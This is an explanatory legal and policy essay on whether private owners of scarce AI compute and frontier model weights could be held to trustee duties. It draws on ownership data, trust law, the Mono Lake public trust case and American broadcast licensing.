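# Trustee and Stewardship Duties for Private Holders of Scarce Compute and Frontier AI

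## Compute, frontier models and the duties of a trustee

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, provided chiefly by specialised chips in data centres. A frontier model is a model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A few private companies own most of the world's AI compute. A few developers, some of them divisions of those companies, control the most capable closed models, which outsiders can send requests to but cannot copy.

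The law treats privately held compute and frontier models as ordinary property. Within the limits of general law, their owners may lease them, sell them, leave them idle or turn a customer away. It is an open question whether the law could make owners hold them as trustees or stewards, with enforceable duties of conservation and care towards the public. No known statute or court decision imposes such a duty. The nearest comparisons are older rules on water and radio frequencies, AI developers' commitments about their own conduct, bills and proposals, and the terms on which developers released their strongest models in 2026.

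*Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) distinguishes three senses of "compute": the number of calculations a task needs, the hardware that performs them, and the whole stack of hardware and software. The hardware matters most here because a legal duty has to attach to something a person can own or control. Chips train a model by adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how it behaves. They then run the finished model to answer requests, which engineers call inference.

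Chips and model weights are different kinds of property. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that chips are tangible, easy to count and easy to withhold from a particular user. Model weights are easy to share and non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of a copy doesn't reduce anyone else's.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

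The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google owned about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting each into a number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, based on peak speed. The totals are therefore a rough guide to useful work, and the data leave out some owners.

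The company that uses a chip may not own it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very little of the hardware they run on and rent computing capacity from cloud providers. The estimates of use below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the information on suppliers comes mostly from its *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents, median) | 90% range | Main source of the hardware |
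|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta, with some rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centres |

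The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI tentatively calculates that roughly 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the five developers probably used less than half of them, though the medians come to about half of the lower figure. The rest probably went to smaller developers, non-language models, and the recommendation systems that choose advertisements and posts. A duty that bound only frontier developers would therefore miss roughly half the world's chips. Binding only the chips' owners would put the duty on companies that often do not decide what their tenants run.

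Tenancies also change hands quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis belonging to its rival xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The deal also covered part of a second site, and Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal story syndicated in Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic also approached Meta for capacity, and that Meta's managers debated the request and declined for the time being. The owner's power is therefore mainly to choose the tenant and set the length of the lease, while the tenant decides what work to run. If a statute named "the holder" as trustee without specifying which power it meant, each company could claim that the duty fell on the other.

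Third-party claims on compute add a further complication. Epoch AI notes that outside investors own part of some data centres and that other clusters serve as collateral for loans. A lender with a prior claim on the chips would want to know whether a public duty attached to them still applies after the borrower defaults.

The distinction between AI developers and cloud providers is also becoming less clear. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX both entered Synergy Research Group's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. That market is also concentrated at the top. *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (TelecomTV, 2026) gives Synergy's shares as 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google. But these shares cover all cloud services, and AI-specific services make up only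 about a third of the total, so the chip ownership estimates better measure who holds AI compute.

### The shortage, and how long it may last

Buyers want more compute than sellers can deliver. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in late October 2026, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The consultancy SemiAnalysis, cited by Hindustan Times, found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using another data provider, found a 35% rise for the H100 since January and a 160% rise for the newer H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The two H100 figures cover different periods, but both show prices rising.

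The shortage affects more than price. Cloud providers that once rented small clusters without a long commitment now ask start-ups for multiyear contracts, with as much as 30% paid up front and sometimes a guarantor. Developers also ration their own customers. Anthropic has metered use at peak hours, and OpenAI gave up its Sora video application partly to free chips for other products, as Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reported in April. Some of the apparent demand is precautionary, though. The October story describes companies signing for more capacity than they need, and start-ups reselling what they could not use. Such hoarding makes a shortage look worse than it is, and a duty to avoid waste might cover it.

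The shortage may ease as companies build more capacity. Amazon expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, expects to pass $300 billion in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, a report on the Taiwanese news site of the United Daily News group. The research firm Gartner forecasts $6 trillion of AI infrastructure spending from 2027 to 2030 but doubts that AI revenue will support profitable returns on all of it, according to The Daily Upside's *Alphabet and Microsoft Earnings Will Put Investors' AI Stress to the Test*. Gartner also thinks that 80% of the "neoclouds", young companies that do little except rent out chips, could lose their independence by 2030. Overbuilding would make compute cheaper, but ownership would become more concentrated if the hyperscalers then bought up the failed neoclouds.

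The other reason is that any given level of capability tends to get cheaper over time. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and Sastry and colleagues add that better algorithms raise capability without requiring more investment. Work that needs a very large cluster this year should need a smaller one later, even though the rent on a given chip has lately gone up. This helps a hospital or university that would be content with last year's best model much more than it helps anyone who wants to work at the frontier, because the frontier keeps advancing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naïve, two developers that start with 20% of world compute and keep growing a third faster than everyone else end up with about 80% within five years.

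Supply is also constrained in the near term. Hood blamed late deliveries from outside suppliers for part of Microsoft's lower-than-expected spending. The market research firm TrendForce expects memory chips, which every AI server needs, to stay in short supply through 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. On this evidence the shortage will probably outlast 2027, but nothing suggests that it is permanent. Manufacturers can make more chips, whereas the supply of radio spectrum is fixed. American broadcasting law has the longest experience with using scarcity to justify a legal duty. If scarcity does justify a duty over compute, that duty would need a rule for when it lapses.

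### The parts of a trust

A trust is an arrangement in which one person, the trustee, holds identified property for the benefit of others, the beneficiaries, or for a purpose. The trustee owes duties to the beneficiaries, and somebody can go to court if the trustee fails in them. Suppose a woman leaves a block of flats to a trustee, with the rent to go to her son for life and the building to her grandchildren after he dies. The trustee has legal title and can sign leases, but the benefit belongs to the family, and any of them can sue. The state attorney general is the main enforcer of a charitable trust, which serves a public purpose. A purpose trust has a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so someone must be given the power to enforce it.

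The trustee of the flats owes a duty of loyalty, which forbids putting the trustee's own interest, or a third party's, ahead of the beneficiaries'. The trustee may not buy the building cheaply or give the repair contract to a brother-in-law as a favour. The duty of care requires the skill and caution that the role demands, so the trustee insures the building and hires competent people. The duty of impartiality requires the trustee to balance the interests of the son and the grandchildren. Charging the highest possible rent while letting the roof rot would favour the present over the future, and keeping the flats empty to prevent wear would do the reverse. The trustee must also avoid waste, which covers both damaging the property and failing to put it to reasonable use. If a trustee breaches these duties, a court can order the trustee to make good the loss or hand over the profit, and it can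 appoint a replacement.

Duties of loyalty and care apply well beyond trusts. A fiduciary is anyone the law requires to use power over someone else's interests for that person's benefit, such as a lawyer, company director or money manager. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) draws on the legal scholar Tamar Frankel to describe the features these relationships share. The fiduciary offers a socially desirable service that usually needs expertise. To provide it, the fiduciary must receive property or power from someone else. Handing it over exposes that person to risk, and monitoring the fiduciary closely would cost too much.

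A large holder of compute fits most of this description. Its service is useful and expert, its choices can do harm, and outsiders cannot easily check how its chips are used. But nobody entrusted the chips to it. Google, for example, designed or bought its chips with its own money. This is the central legal difficulty in treating compute holders as trustees. Either an owner creates the trust voluntarily, or a legislature imposes the duty and defends it against the objection that the public never had an interest in the property. Boine mentions courts that have extended the list of fiduciaries to spouses, mediators and mortgage brokers, so the list is at least not closed.

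Other fiduciaries, regulated companies and self-described stewards look like trustees but are not. A lawyer or a company director is a fiduciary but need not hold any trust property, and the director owes a duty to the company and its shareholders. If a statute also required the director to be loyal to the public, the two duties would conflict whenever the best-paying customer was not the most deserving one. A regulated company, such as an electricity supplier, must obey its licence and the rules on prices and service, which an agency usually enforces, but may otherwise pursue profit. A self-described steward has said it intends to look after something for others, and can change its mind unless a contract, a trust or a law binds it.

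### What conservation means for chips and for weights

Conserving a resource usually means using less of it now so that more remains later, as when a forest is left standing. But a chip-hour, the work one chip can do in an hour, cannot be stored. If a chip sits idle for an hour, that hour of work is lost to everyone, and the holder saves only some electricity and wear.

Leaving a chip idle also does not preserve it for a later generation. Andreessen Horowitz's comparison assumes a useful life of six years, during which newer designs overtake the old ones. Old chips have held their value well in 2026. Asianet Newsable reports that even six-year-old A100s rented for more in the autumn than in January, and that every model in the comparison fetched between 9% and 143% more than steady depreciation would predict. But these prices reflect a shortage and were compiled by an investor, and they give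 no reason to think that a chip bought today will be worth much in 2040. The industry is also putting more of its money into equipment that wears out fast. According to 聯合新聞網, about 75% of Microsoft's capital spending now goes to short-lived assets such as processors, up from half the year before.

A trustee who holds a wasting asset, such as a lease with ten years to run, can still be fair to later beneficiaries by selling it and reinvesting, or by setting aside part of the income to replace it. Chips are also wasting assets, so a rule requiring their holder to save them for the future would destroy value. To be impartial between generations, the holder would have to rely on money, land, buildings and power connections, which last longer than any chip.

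A company can, by contrast, copy weights exactly and store them for decades, and using them does not degrade them. But it can lose control of them. Unlike a landowner whose timber is stolen, a company whose weights are stolen still has them, but so does someone nobody chose. A leak is also hard to undo because the thief can make further copies.

"Conservation" could therefore mean at least four things in this field, and they can conflict. It could mean avoiding waste, so that chips do not sit idle under contracts signed as a precaution. Idle time is fairly easy to police because, as Sastry and colleagues note, outsiders can measure and verify computing power. Wasteful use is much harder to police, since an enforcer would have to decide whether ranking videos is a worse use of a chip than testing drugs. Conservation could also mean reserving capacity for a purpose such as safety research or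 public science. Leaving reserved chips idle until a worthy project is ready is itself wasteful, so a sensible rule would let paying customers use them until then.

For weights, conservation could mean security against theft, which favours fewer copies and tighter access. It could also mean preserving old models after a developer withdraws them from sale. Storage alone costs little, but keeping an old model available to users takes chips away from newer ones, and each extra copy must be guarded against theft. A statute that merely required a developer to "conserve" its models would let the developer choose among these aims.

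### Five questions

A company can use words such as "trust" and "stewardship" without committing itself to anything, so five questions are worth asking about any arrangement that uses them. What property or power does it cover? Who holds that property or power? For whom do they hold it? What duty do they owe? Who can enforce that duty, and with what remedy?

In his 2026 manifesto on AI, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, writes that there will always be "a finite amount of compute" and that the significant majority of it should go towards people's individual goals, as Goodman (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*. In trust terms, the property is compute, the holders are Meta and companies like it, and the beneficiaries are people in general. The manifesto also contains something like a duty, but "significant majority" has no number attached, and a company could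 claim that almost any consumer product serves someone's goals. No user, regulator or court is given a way to hold Meta to the allocation, and Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, sums up the manifesto's position as "trust us". She proposes binding regulation, including access rules and disclosure of who receives capacity and at what price. Those rules would give the public an enforcer without making Meta a trustee.

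## Mono Lake: when a private right is subject to a public trust

The public trust doctrine is a rule of American property law under which a state holds certain natural resources, above all navigable waters and the land beneath them, as trustee for its people, including those not yet born. The doctrine is relevant to compute because courts have used it to limit rights that others had already acquired and come to rely on.

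Lawyers trace the rule to the sixth-century Institutes of Justinian, which listed the air, running water, and the sea and its shores as common to mankind. Under English common law the sovereign owned navigable waterways as trustee for the people, and American states took over that role when they joined the Union. *The Public Trust Doctrine* (Quirke, 2016), a primer from the University of Oregon's law school, dates the first American case to 1821.

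### From the Chicago waterfront to Mono Lake

The leading case is *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892). The Illinois legislature had granted the railroad about 1,000 acres of submerged land, nearly the whole Chicago waterfront, and revoked the grant four years later. The United States Supreme Court upheld the revocation. It held that a state could grant small parcels for wharves and docks, which help the public use the water, or parcels that could be granted without harming the rest. A state could not give away an entire harbour, because that would prevent every later legislature from protecting the public's interest. The court accepted that the state might have to pay for improvements the railroad had built.

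California's courts applied the same reasoning to buyers of tidelands. In *People v. California Fish Co.* (1913), the state had sold about 80,000 acres. The court held that the buyers owned the soil subject to a public easement, a right to use the land for navigation and commerce. It awarded no compensation because the buyers had never owned the land free of that easement. In *Marks v. Whitney* (1971), the court added preserving tidelands in their natural state to the list of public uses.

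By then the law professor Joseph Sax had published *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law* (1970), still the best-known article on the subject. Sax saw the doctrine as a way for citizens to challenge agencies that gave public resources to well-organised private interests. He wanted judges to look harder at decisions that went against a scattered public and send doubtful ones back to the legislature. According to *The Public Trust Doctrine at Mono Lake*, a short history on a Mono Basin research site, a Berkeley student named Tim Such read Sax and was the first to suggest using the doctrine in court to save the lake. In 1979 the National Audubon Society and the Mono Lake Committee, a local campaign group, sued Los Angeles.

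### How the state's duty limited the city's right

Mono Lake is a large salt lake east of Yosemite. It has no fish, but its brine shrimp feed huge numbers of migrating birds. In 1940 the state gave the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power (LADWP) a permit to take almost all the water from four of the five streams that feed the lake. Local people objected, but the state's water officials replied that they had no choice because the law ranked domestic supply as the highest use of water. By October 1979 the surface had dropped 43 feet and the lake had shrunk from 85 square miles to about 60. Coyotes could walk to a former island where gulls nested and eat the chicks.

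In *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), the Supreme Court of California found that the public trust covers Mono Lake's water, bed and shores because boats can navigate the lake. Under *Marks v. Whitney*, the purposes of the trust include protecting birds and scenery. But the city took its water from creeks too small to navigate. The court relied partly on an 1884 decision that had stopped gold miners from washing debris into a tributary of the Sacramento River, and concluded that the trust protects a lake from the diversion of its tributaries, whether or not boats can use them.

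In California the people own the water, and a licence like the city's gives only a right to use it. The state cannot give up its power to supervise that use, so nobody can acquire a vested right (one the state can no longer disturb) to take water in a way that harms the trust. LADWP had claimed a perpetual right of this kind.

The court also refused to let the trust override every water right, because much of California depends on diverted water. The state may license a diversion that harms a lake, but it must first consider the harm and avoid it where feasible, and it must keep the decision under review afterwards. No public body had weighed the needs of Los Angeles against the damage to Mono Lake, so the city's rights were open to reconsideration.

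Under this reasoning, the state owes the duty to the public. Los Angeles did not become a trustee, so it owed the public no loyalty and could go on serving its own customers. But it could no longer insist that the state leave its licence alone. The city's water department, LADWP, is a public body, but the court said that its rule applied to LADWP "or any other party", and the railroad and the tideland buyers were private.

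A separate rule did bind the city directly. Since 1928 the California constitution has limited every water right to reasonable use and forbidden waste. The campaigners chose not to rely on this rule. It may be a better model for compute than the public trust, because it is meant to put water to the fullest beneficial use, and an idle chip-hour can't be recovered. But like the public trust, it governs something that belongs to the people of the state.

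### The lake since 1983

The court left open how much water the city could take. A county court halted the diversions in 1989, and after a 43-day hearing the State Water Resources Control Board issued Decision 1631 in 1994. It set a target lake level of 6,392 feet above sea level, which the board expected the lake to reach by 2014, according to the State Water Board's *Mono Lake Basin* page. Until the lake reaches 6,391 feet, the city may take no water when the surface is below 6,377 feet, 4,500 acre-feet a year when it is between 6,377 and 6,380 feet, and 16,000 acre-feet a year above that. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.

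According to the Mono Lake Committee (2026), the lake stood at 6,382.9 feet on 1 June 2026, roughly eight feet higher than in 1994 and nine feet short of the target. The committee's *2026–2027 Mono Lake level forecast report* (2026) predicts a fall of several inches by next April.

The city's share of responsibility for the shortfall is disputed. Climate scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), whose model the board commissioned, estimated that the lake would be about four feet higher without the city's diversions and that climate change has lowered it by about 2.6 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mono Lake water levels are well below what's required* (2026). Stopping the exports, which supply about 2% of the city's water, would roughly double the chance of reaching the target within 20 years. LADWP managers responded that rain, runoff and evaporation matter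 more and that outside experts had not reviewed the model. LADWP also reports that it has cut its deliveries from the basin by 85% since 1994 and that it exported 15,900 acre-feet in the year to March 2026, just under the limit.

The city can therefore comply fully with its licence while the lake misses its target. The 16,000 acre-foot allowance applies across an eleven-foot band of lake levels, whether the water is rising or falling. A clause quoted by LADWP (2026) in a letter to the board provides for a hearing if the lake has not reached 6,391 feet by 28 September 2020. The board did not tell its staff to prepare for a hearing on changing the diversions until March 2026, according to a public notice from the State Water Board (2026). Anyone drafting a similar duty for compute would do well to make the limit tighten automatically, without agency action, when the holder or the regulator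 misses a target.

### What the trustee owes, and who can sue

Quirke sets out the state's duties as a trustee, drawing on the work of the Oregon law professor Mary Christina Wood. The duty of protection requires the state to actively prevent "substantial impairment" of the resource. The duty against waste lets the present generation use what the resource yields, such as timber that regrows, but not deplete the resource itself. If the state sells a non-renewable resource, it should put the proceeds into a fund for later generations. The duty of restoration requires the state to repair damage and recover the cost from whoever caused it. The state should also prefer public uses to private ones and should not privatise the resource unless this serves the public. It also has duties of conduct, which are to act loyally, in good faith, and with skill and caution, to supervise its agents, and to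 account properly to the beneficiaries.

Quirke wrote this list as an advocate, partly to help citizens hold governments to account, and acknowledges that courts have borrowed these duties from private trust law only to varying degrees. The Mono Lake court asked only that the state consider the trust and protect it where feasible, which is much less than the list requires.

In California any member of the public can bring a claim of harm to the trust, a rule that goes back to *Marks v. Whitney*. The National Audubon Society therefore needed neither a water right nor land on the shore to sue. The 1983 decision also let claimants choose between the water board and the courts. A court can declare what the state owes, forbid a harmful use or order a restoration plan. Other states differ, and the federal government denies that the doctrine binds it. In *PPL Montana v. Montana* (2012) the United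 States Supreme Court called the doctrine a matter of state law, so it would be hard to base a nationwide claim on it.

### Would the doctrine reach compute?

An argument for applying the public trust to compute would run roughly as follows:

1. The public trust covers resources that concern the whole people, and courts can add to the list as public needs change.
2. Compute has become such a resource.
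3. The state is therefore trustee of the compute within its borders.
4. Anyone who acquires a trust resource takes it subject to the trust.
5. So the state may limit or reallocate what the holders do with their compute, and must protect the public's interest in it where feasible.

Quirke cites decisions extending the trust to wetlands, groundwater, parks and, in a few courts, the atmosphere, but these are all natural resources or public land. The Supreme Court of California also rejected the state attorney general's argument that any public purpose counts as a trust use, because the trust would then restrict nothing. An argument that compute qualifies because society depends on it has a similar defect, since it would also cover steel, insulin and bank credit.

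Manufacturers can make more chips, but a state could not replace a lake it failed to protect. A rule that made chips less profitable to own might even reduce the number that companies order. A defender could reply that the largest clusters may still stay in a few hands, but competition law or access rules would address that concentration more directly than a doctrine about preserving nature.

The argument is weakest on ownership. Illinois gave the railroad its land, and California sold the tidelands and licensed the city's water. Each holder's right came from the state, so a court could ask what interest the state had kept. Chips never belonged to the state, so it could not have kept an interest in them. *City of Berkeley v. Superior Court* (1980) shows that courts will enforce the trust even on land long thought free of it, so an owner's surprise is no defence, but that land had also come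 from the state, under an 1870 statute.

Private finance makes the difficulty worse. The tideland buyers received no compensation because they lost nothing they had owned. A company that bought its chips with its own money would lose something, and could argue that the state had taken its property. Some data centres benefit from tax relief or public land, and governments can attach conditions to such help. Those conditions would bind the companies that accepted it, but would not show that the public had a prior claim on everyone's chips.

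Even a court that accepted the whole argument would make the state the trustee, not Google or Microsoft. The public could then sue the state for poor supervision, but the companies would owe no new duty of loyalty. The court would also have no measurable standard to apply, because nobody has proposed an equivalent for compute of the water level that the water board could set for Mono Lake. A company that disliked one state's rule could also build its next cluster in another state.

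Legal scholars had doubts about expanding the doctrine long before anyone proposed applying it to compute. Richard Lazarus, who appears among the federal government's lawyers in the Mono Lake case, argued in a 1986 *Iowa Law Review* article that modern statutes had made the doctrine largely unnecessary. Governments can now protect resources by regulating their use, and in his view the fiction of trust ownership hinders that effort. James Huffman, another law professor, objected that the public's right was historically a narrow easement, and that judges who enlarge it take decisions about property away from elected legislatures.

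Both objections are stronger for chips than for lakes. A legislature can regulate data centres without claiming any interest in what is inside them. Calling the state a trustee would add a duty on the state to act and a defence against claims for compensation. But a statute can create that duty by itself, and the defence depends on a prior public title, which does not exist for compute.

Mono Lake also provides the best answer to the critics. By 1969 the legislature had told the water board to consider wildlife and recreation, but when the campaigners sued ten years later, nobody had reconsidered the city's rights. The power to regulate had not been enough to make the state act. A compute statute could address this problem without the doctrine by letting citizens sue an agency that fails to act.

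### Water, land and power

A narrower extension would apply the trust to the natural resources that data centres use, but not to the chips. The creeks came under the trust because draining them harmed the lake. By the same reasoning, if cooling a data centre lowers a protected river, the state can supervise the withdrawal regardless of what equipment the water cools.

In California this would need little new law. If a data centre buys water from a city, the trust would limit the city's right to that water, and the city would have to pass the limit on to its customers. Some states extend the trust beyond rivers and lakes. Vermont, for example, has declared its groundwater a public trust resource and, as Quirke describes, requires a showing of public benefit for the riskiest activities that affect it.

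Land is a harder case because the trust would apply to tidelands that a state leased for a data centre, but not to an ordinary parcel with no trust history. Electricity is manufactured, so it raises the same problem as chips, except that some of it is generated with trust water. Los Angeles built hydroelectric plants along the aqueduct whose diversions lowered Mono Lake, and a state that cuts such diversions also cuts the power they generate.

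To supervise any of this, the state needs to know how much water data centres use. In California, Assembly Bill 2469 would make developers disclose projected water use before local governments approve a data centre, and Assembly Bill 2619 would make operators report actual use every year. Both bills were moving through the legislature in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Special Water Supply Edition*, a digest of legal news.

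The narrower extension, which protects rivers and aquifers, is the most defensible use of the doctrine in this field. But it gives no one a claim to chip-hours and does not stop a company from hoarding capacity. It could also make compute scarcer by restricting where data centres can operate.

### Other grounds for a public claim

If the public never owned the chips, its claim needs another basis. The international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss offered one in *The Planetary Trust* (1984), where she argued that each generation holds the earth's natural and cultural heritage as trustee for later generations and as beneficiary of earlier ones. Her book *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989) sets out three principles. Each generation should conserve its successors' range of options, pass on the planet in no worse condition than it received it, and keep access to the inheritance fair.

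Because Brown Weiss includes culture, her planetary trust can cover things that people made. It therefore fits the weights of an important model much better than it fits short-lived chips. Its weakness is enforcement, because governments would have to create and empower the representatives she proposed for future generations, such as an ombudsman. Until they do, the trust is a moral claim about what the living owe future generations.

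Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* that developers trained AI systems largely on what the public wrote and discovered, so selling the results only to those who can pay privatises a public inheritance. They compare AI to public libraries and point out that patents and copyrights expire. They would therefore make access to AI a civil right, balanced against the energy that future generations will need.

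They argue that the matter is urgent because demand will outrun supply and companies will restrict access through prices, subscription tiers and geography. They illustrate the possible scale by supposing that 1.47 billion smartphone users each generate 60 AI requests a second, or 88 billion in total. The 60 is an assumption, and the total has every user at peak demand at once, so it is not a forecast. The prediction of rationing still looks sound, because Anthropic already meters use at peak hours.

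The argument from public knowledge rests on a public contribution that came before the private holding, which the public trust argument lacks. But it applies only to models and their outputs, not to the chips. Contributing to something also does not make a person its owner, and individual authors still hold copyright in much of the text. The comparison with patents and copyrights supports a more modest rule than Crowcroft and colleagues want. Those rights give the holder exclusive control for a period and then end, which suggests that a model might pass to the public after some years, not that everyone should have access to the newest one now.

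A third approach treats AI as a commons, a resource that its users govern together. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies the political economist Elinor Ostrom's principles to data, compute, models, knowledge and energy. Ostrom studied irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that communities had managed for centuries without private owners or state control. She drew her principles from features that the lasting ones shared, such as clear boundaries, monitoring, penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence, and a say for users in changing the rules.

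Users of a commons have a say in its rules, whereas in a public trust the state decides and the public can only sue. A commons could work well for a shared cluster. A university laboratory that overran its allocation might get a warning first and a smaller share the next time, under rules the laboratories had agreed on.

Privately held compute fits Ostrom's theory less well. She studied resources from which it is hard to exclude people, such as fisheries, whereas a cloud provider can exclude a customer by closing an account. Garrido-Merchán's examples of pooled compute, the United States National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC supercomputers, exist because governments paid for them. Ostrom's principles can help users share an existing pool, but they don't empower anyone to make a private owner contribute to one.

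## Broadcasters as public trustees of scarce airwaves

American broadcasting law treats a radio or television station with a federal licence as a "public trustee", which must serve the public interest in return for using the airwaves. The duty falls on the private company, whereas at Mono Lake the state was the trustee and the city that took the water owed the public no loyalty. Broadcasting is the closest precedent for a duty on compute holders, because Congress and the courts justified the broadcasters' duty by the scarcity of the airwaves.

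### A free licence in return for public service

Early radio stations interfered with one another's broadcasts. The Commerce Department assigned frequencies under a 1912 statute written for ships' telegraphs until 1926, when a federal court and the Justice Department concluded that it had no power to do so. About 200 new stations went on the air within months. When the Federal Radio Commission took over in 1927, it counted 732 stations competing for roughly 90 frequencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *'Public Interest, Convenience, and Necessity'*, a short history of the licensing rule.

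Congress set the terms of broadcast licensing in the Radio Act of 1927 and carried them into the Communications Act of 1934, which created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The government keeps control of the channels. A station gets exclusive use of a frequency for a limited period, once three years and now up to eight, and can then apply for renewal. For most of the system's history, stations paid nothing for the frequencies themselves. The FCC may grant or renew a licence only if it finds that doing so will serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", a phrase that Congress adapted from railway regulation and has never defined.

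In July 2026, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said broadcasters have a deal with the American people in which they get free access to airwaves worth billions of dollars and in exchange must serve the public interest (Noveck 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*).

The property is clearly a frequency, the holder is a station, and the beneficiaries are the people who can receive its signal. The FCC enforces the duty to them, mainly through its power to refuse to renew the station's license. But the duty is vague, and it is not a duty of loyalty. A station may fill the evening with whatever attracts the most advertising and keep the profit, which a trustee could not do with trust property.

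### How the Supreme Court justified the duty

In 1941 the FCC announced that it would refuse licences to stations whose network contracts restricted their choice of programmes. The networks objected that the agency's only role was to prevent interference. The Supreme Court disagreed in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), reasoning that because there were more applicants than frequencies, somebody had to choose among them, and could not do so on technical competence alone when several applicants were competent.

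The court also treated waste as a reason for regulation. It imagined a town with room for two stations, where one owner obtains both licences and broadcasts the same service on each. The signals don't interfere with each other, but the second frequency is wasted. A rule against this kind of waste covers how the holder uses the resource as well as whether it sits idle, and for chips, use is harder to police than idleness.

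The court rejected the networks' free speech argument because radio, unlike print, could not be open to everyone who wanted to use it. But it warned that the case would have been "wholly different" if Congress had authorised the FCC to choose among applicants by their political, economic or social views. Justice Frank Murphy, who dissented, thought that Congress had not given the FCC power over network contracts. He had seen from events in Europe that radio could become an instrument of oppression, and he wanted courts to read the agency's powers narrowly.

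The second case began in 1964, when a Pennsylvania station broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the FCC ordered the station to provide it. The FCC based its order on the fairness doctrine, a policy that required stations to cover controversial public issues and present opposing views. The Supreme Court upheld the order without dissent in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969).

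The court reasoned that if 100 people want licences and there are only 10 frequencies, 90 must go without, even though all 100 may have an equal claim. The ten who succeed therefore have no better constitutional right to broadcast than the others. Because the government could have made many people share each frequency by the hour or the day, it may instead take the milder step of giving one company the whole frequency and requiring it to act as "a proxy or fiduciary" for its community. The court concluded that the rights of viewers and listeners come before those of broadcasters.

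The broadcasters predicted that stations would avoid controversy so they would not owe anyone free time. The court called this speculative and said it could reconsider if experience proved them right. It also rejected their complaint that the rules were too vague, because Cook's right to reply was clear enough and the FCC's earlier decisions gave guidance. But the court did not say how it would rule if the government stopped a station from carrying a programme, or if the official view came to dominate the airwaves.

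The broadcasters also argued that scarcity was over. The court replied that demand for spectrum had grown along with the technology for using it. All 40 commercial channels in the main television band were taken in the ten largest markets, although higher frequencies still had room in many places. Even where channels were free, the court added, established stations had audiences and network ties that newcomers could not easily match, and they had this lead because the government had picked them first.

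### The objection that everything is scarce

The economist Ronald Coase had already attacked the scarcity argument in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). He pointed out that nearly all resources, including land and labour, are scarce, and that societies usually ration them by price. He blamed the confusion of the 1920s on the lack of property rights in frequencies. If the government defined and sold those rights, buyers could trade frequencies without an agency judging anyone's programmes.

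Robert Bork, then a federal appeals judge, wrote in *TRAC v. FCC* (1986) that newsprint, ink and delivery trucks are scarce too, yet this does not entitle the government to regulate what newspapers print. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court had struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers. The only daily newspaper in a town can be harder to compete with than a radio station, but its owner holds no government licence.

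Coase's objection defeats the claim that scarcity by itself creates a public duty. It is weaker against the argument that broadcasters owe the public something because the government gave them their frequencies. A newspaper buys its newsprint, whereas a station received its frequency free and the state punishes anyone else who uses it. The public can reasonably ask for something in return. But it could ask for money instead of service, and a company that had paid full price for its frequency would then owe nothing more. Resale complicates the argument because many owners paid for the value of the licence when they bought their stations, but that money went to the previous owner, not to the public.

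The objection applies fully to compute, because the holders received no such gift and prices already ration chip-hours. A legislature might dislike the result, for instance because it leaves universities with too little, but its complaint would be about how markets distribute things, not about chips in particular.

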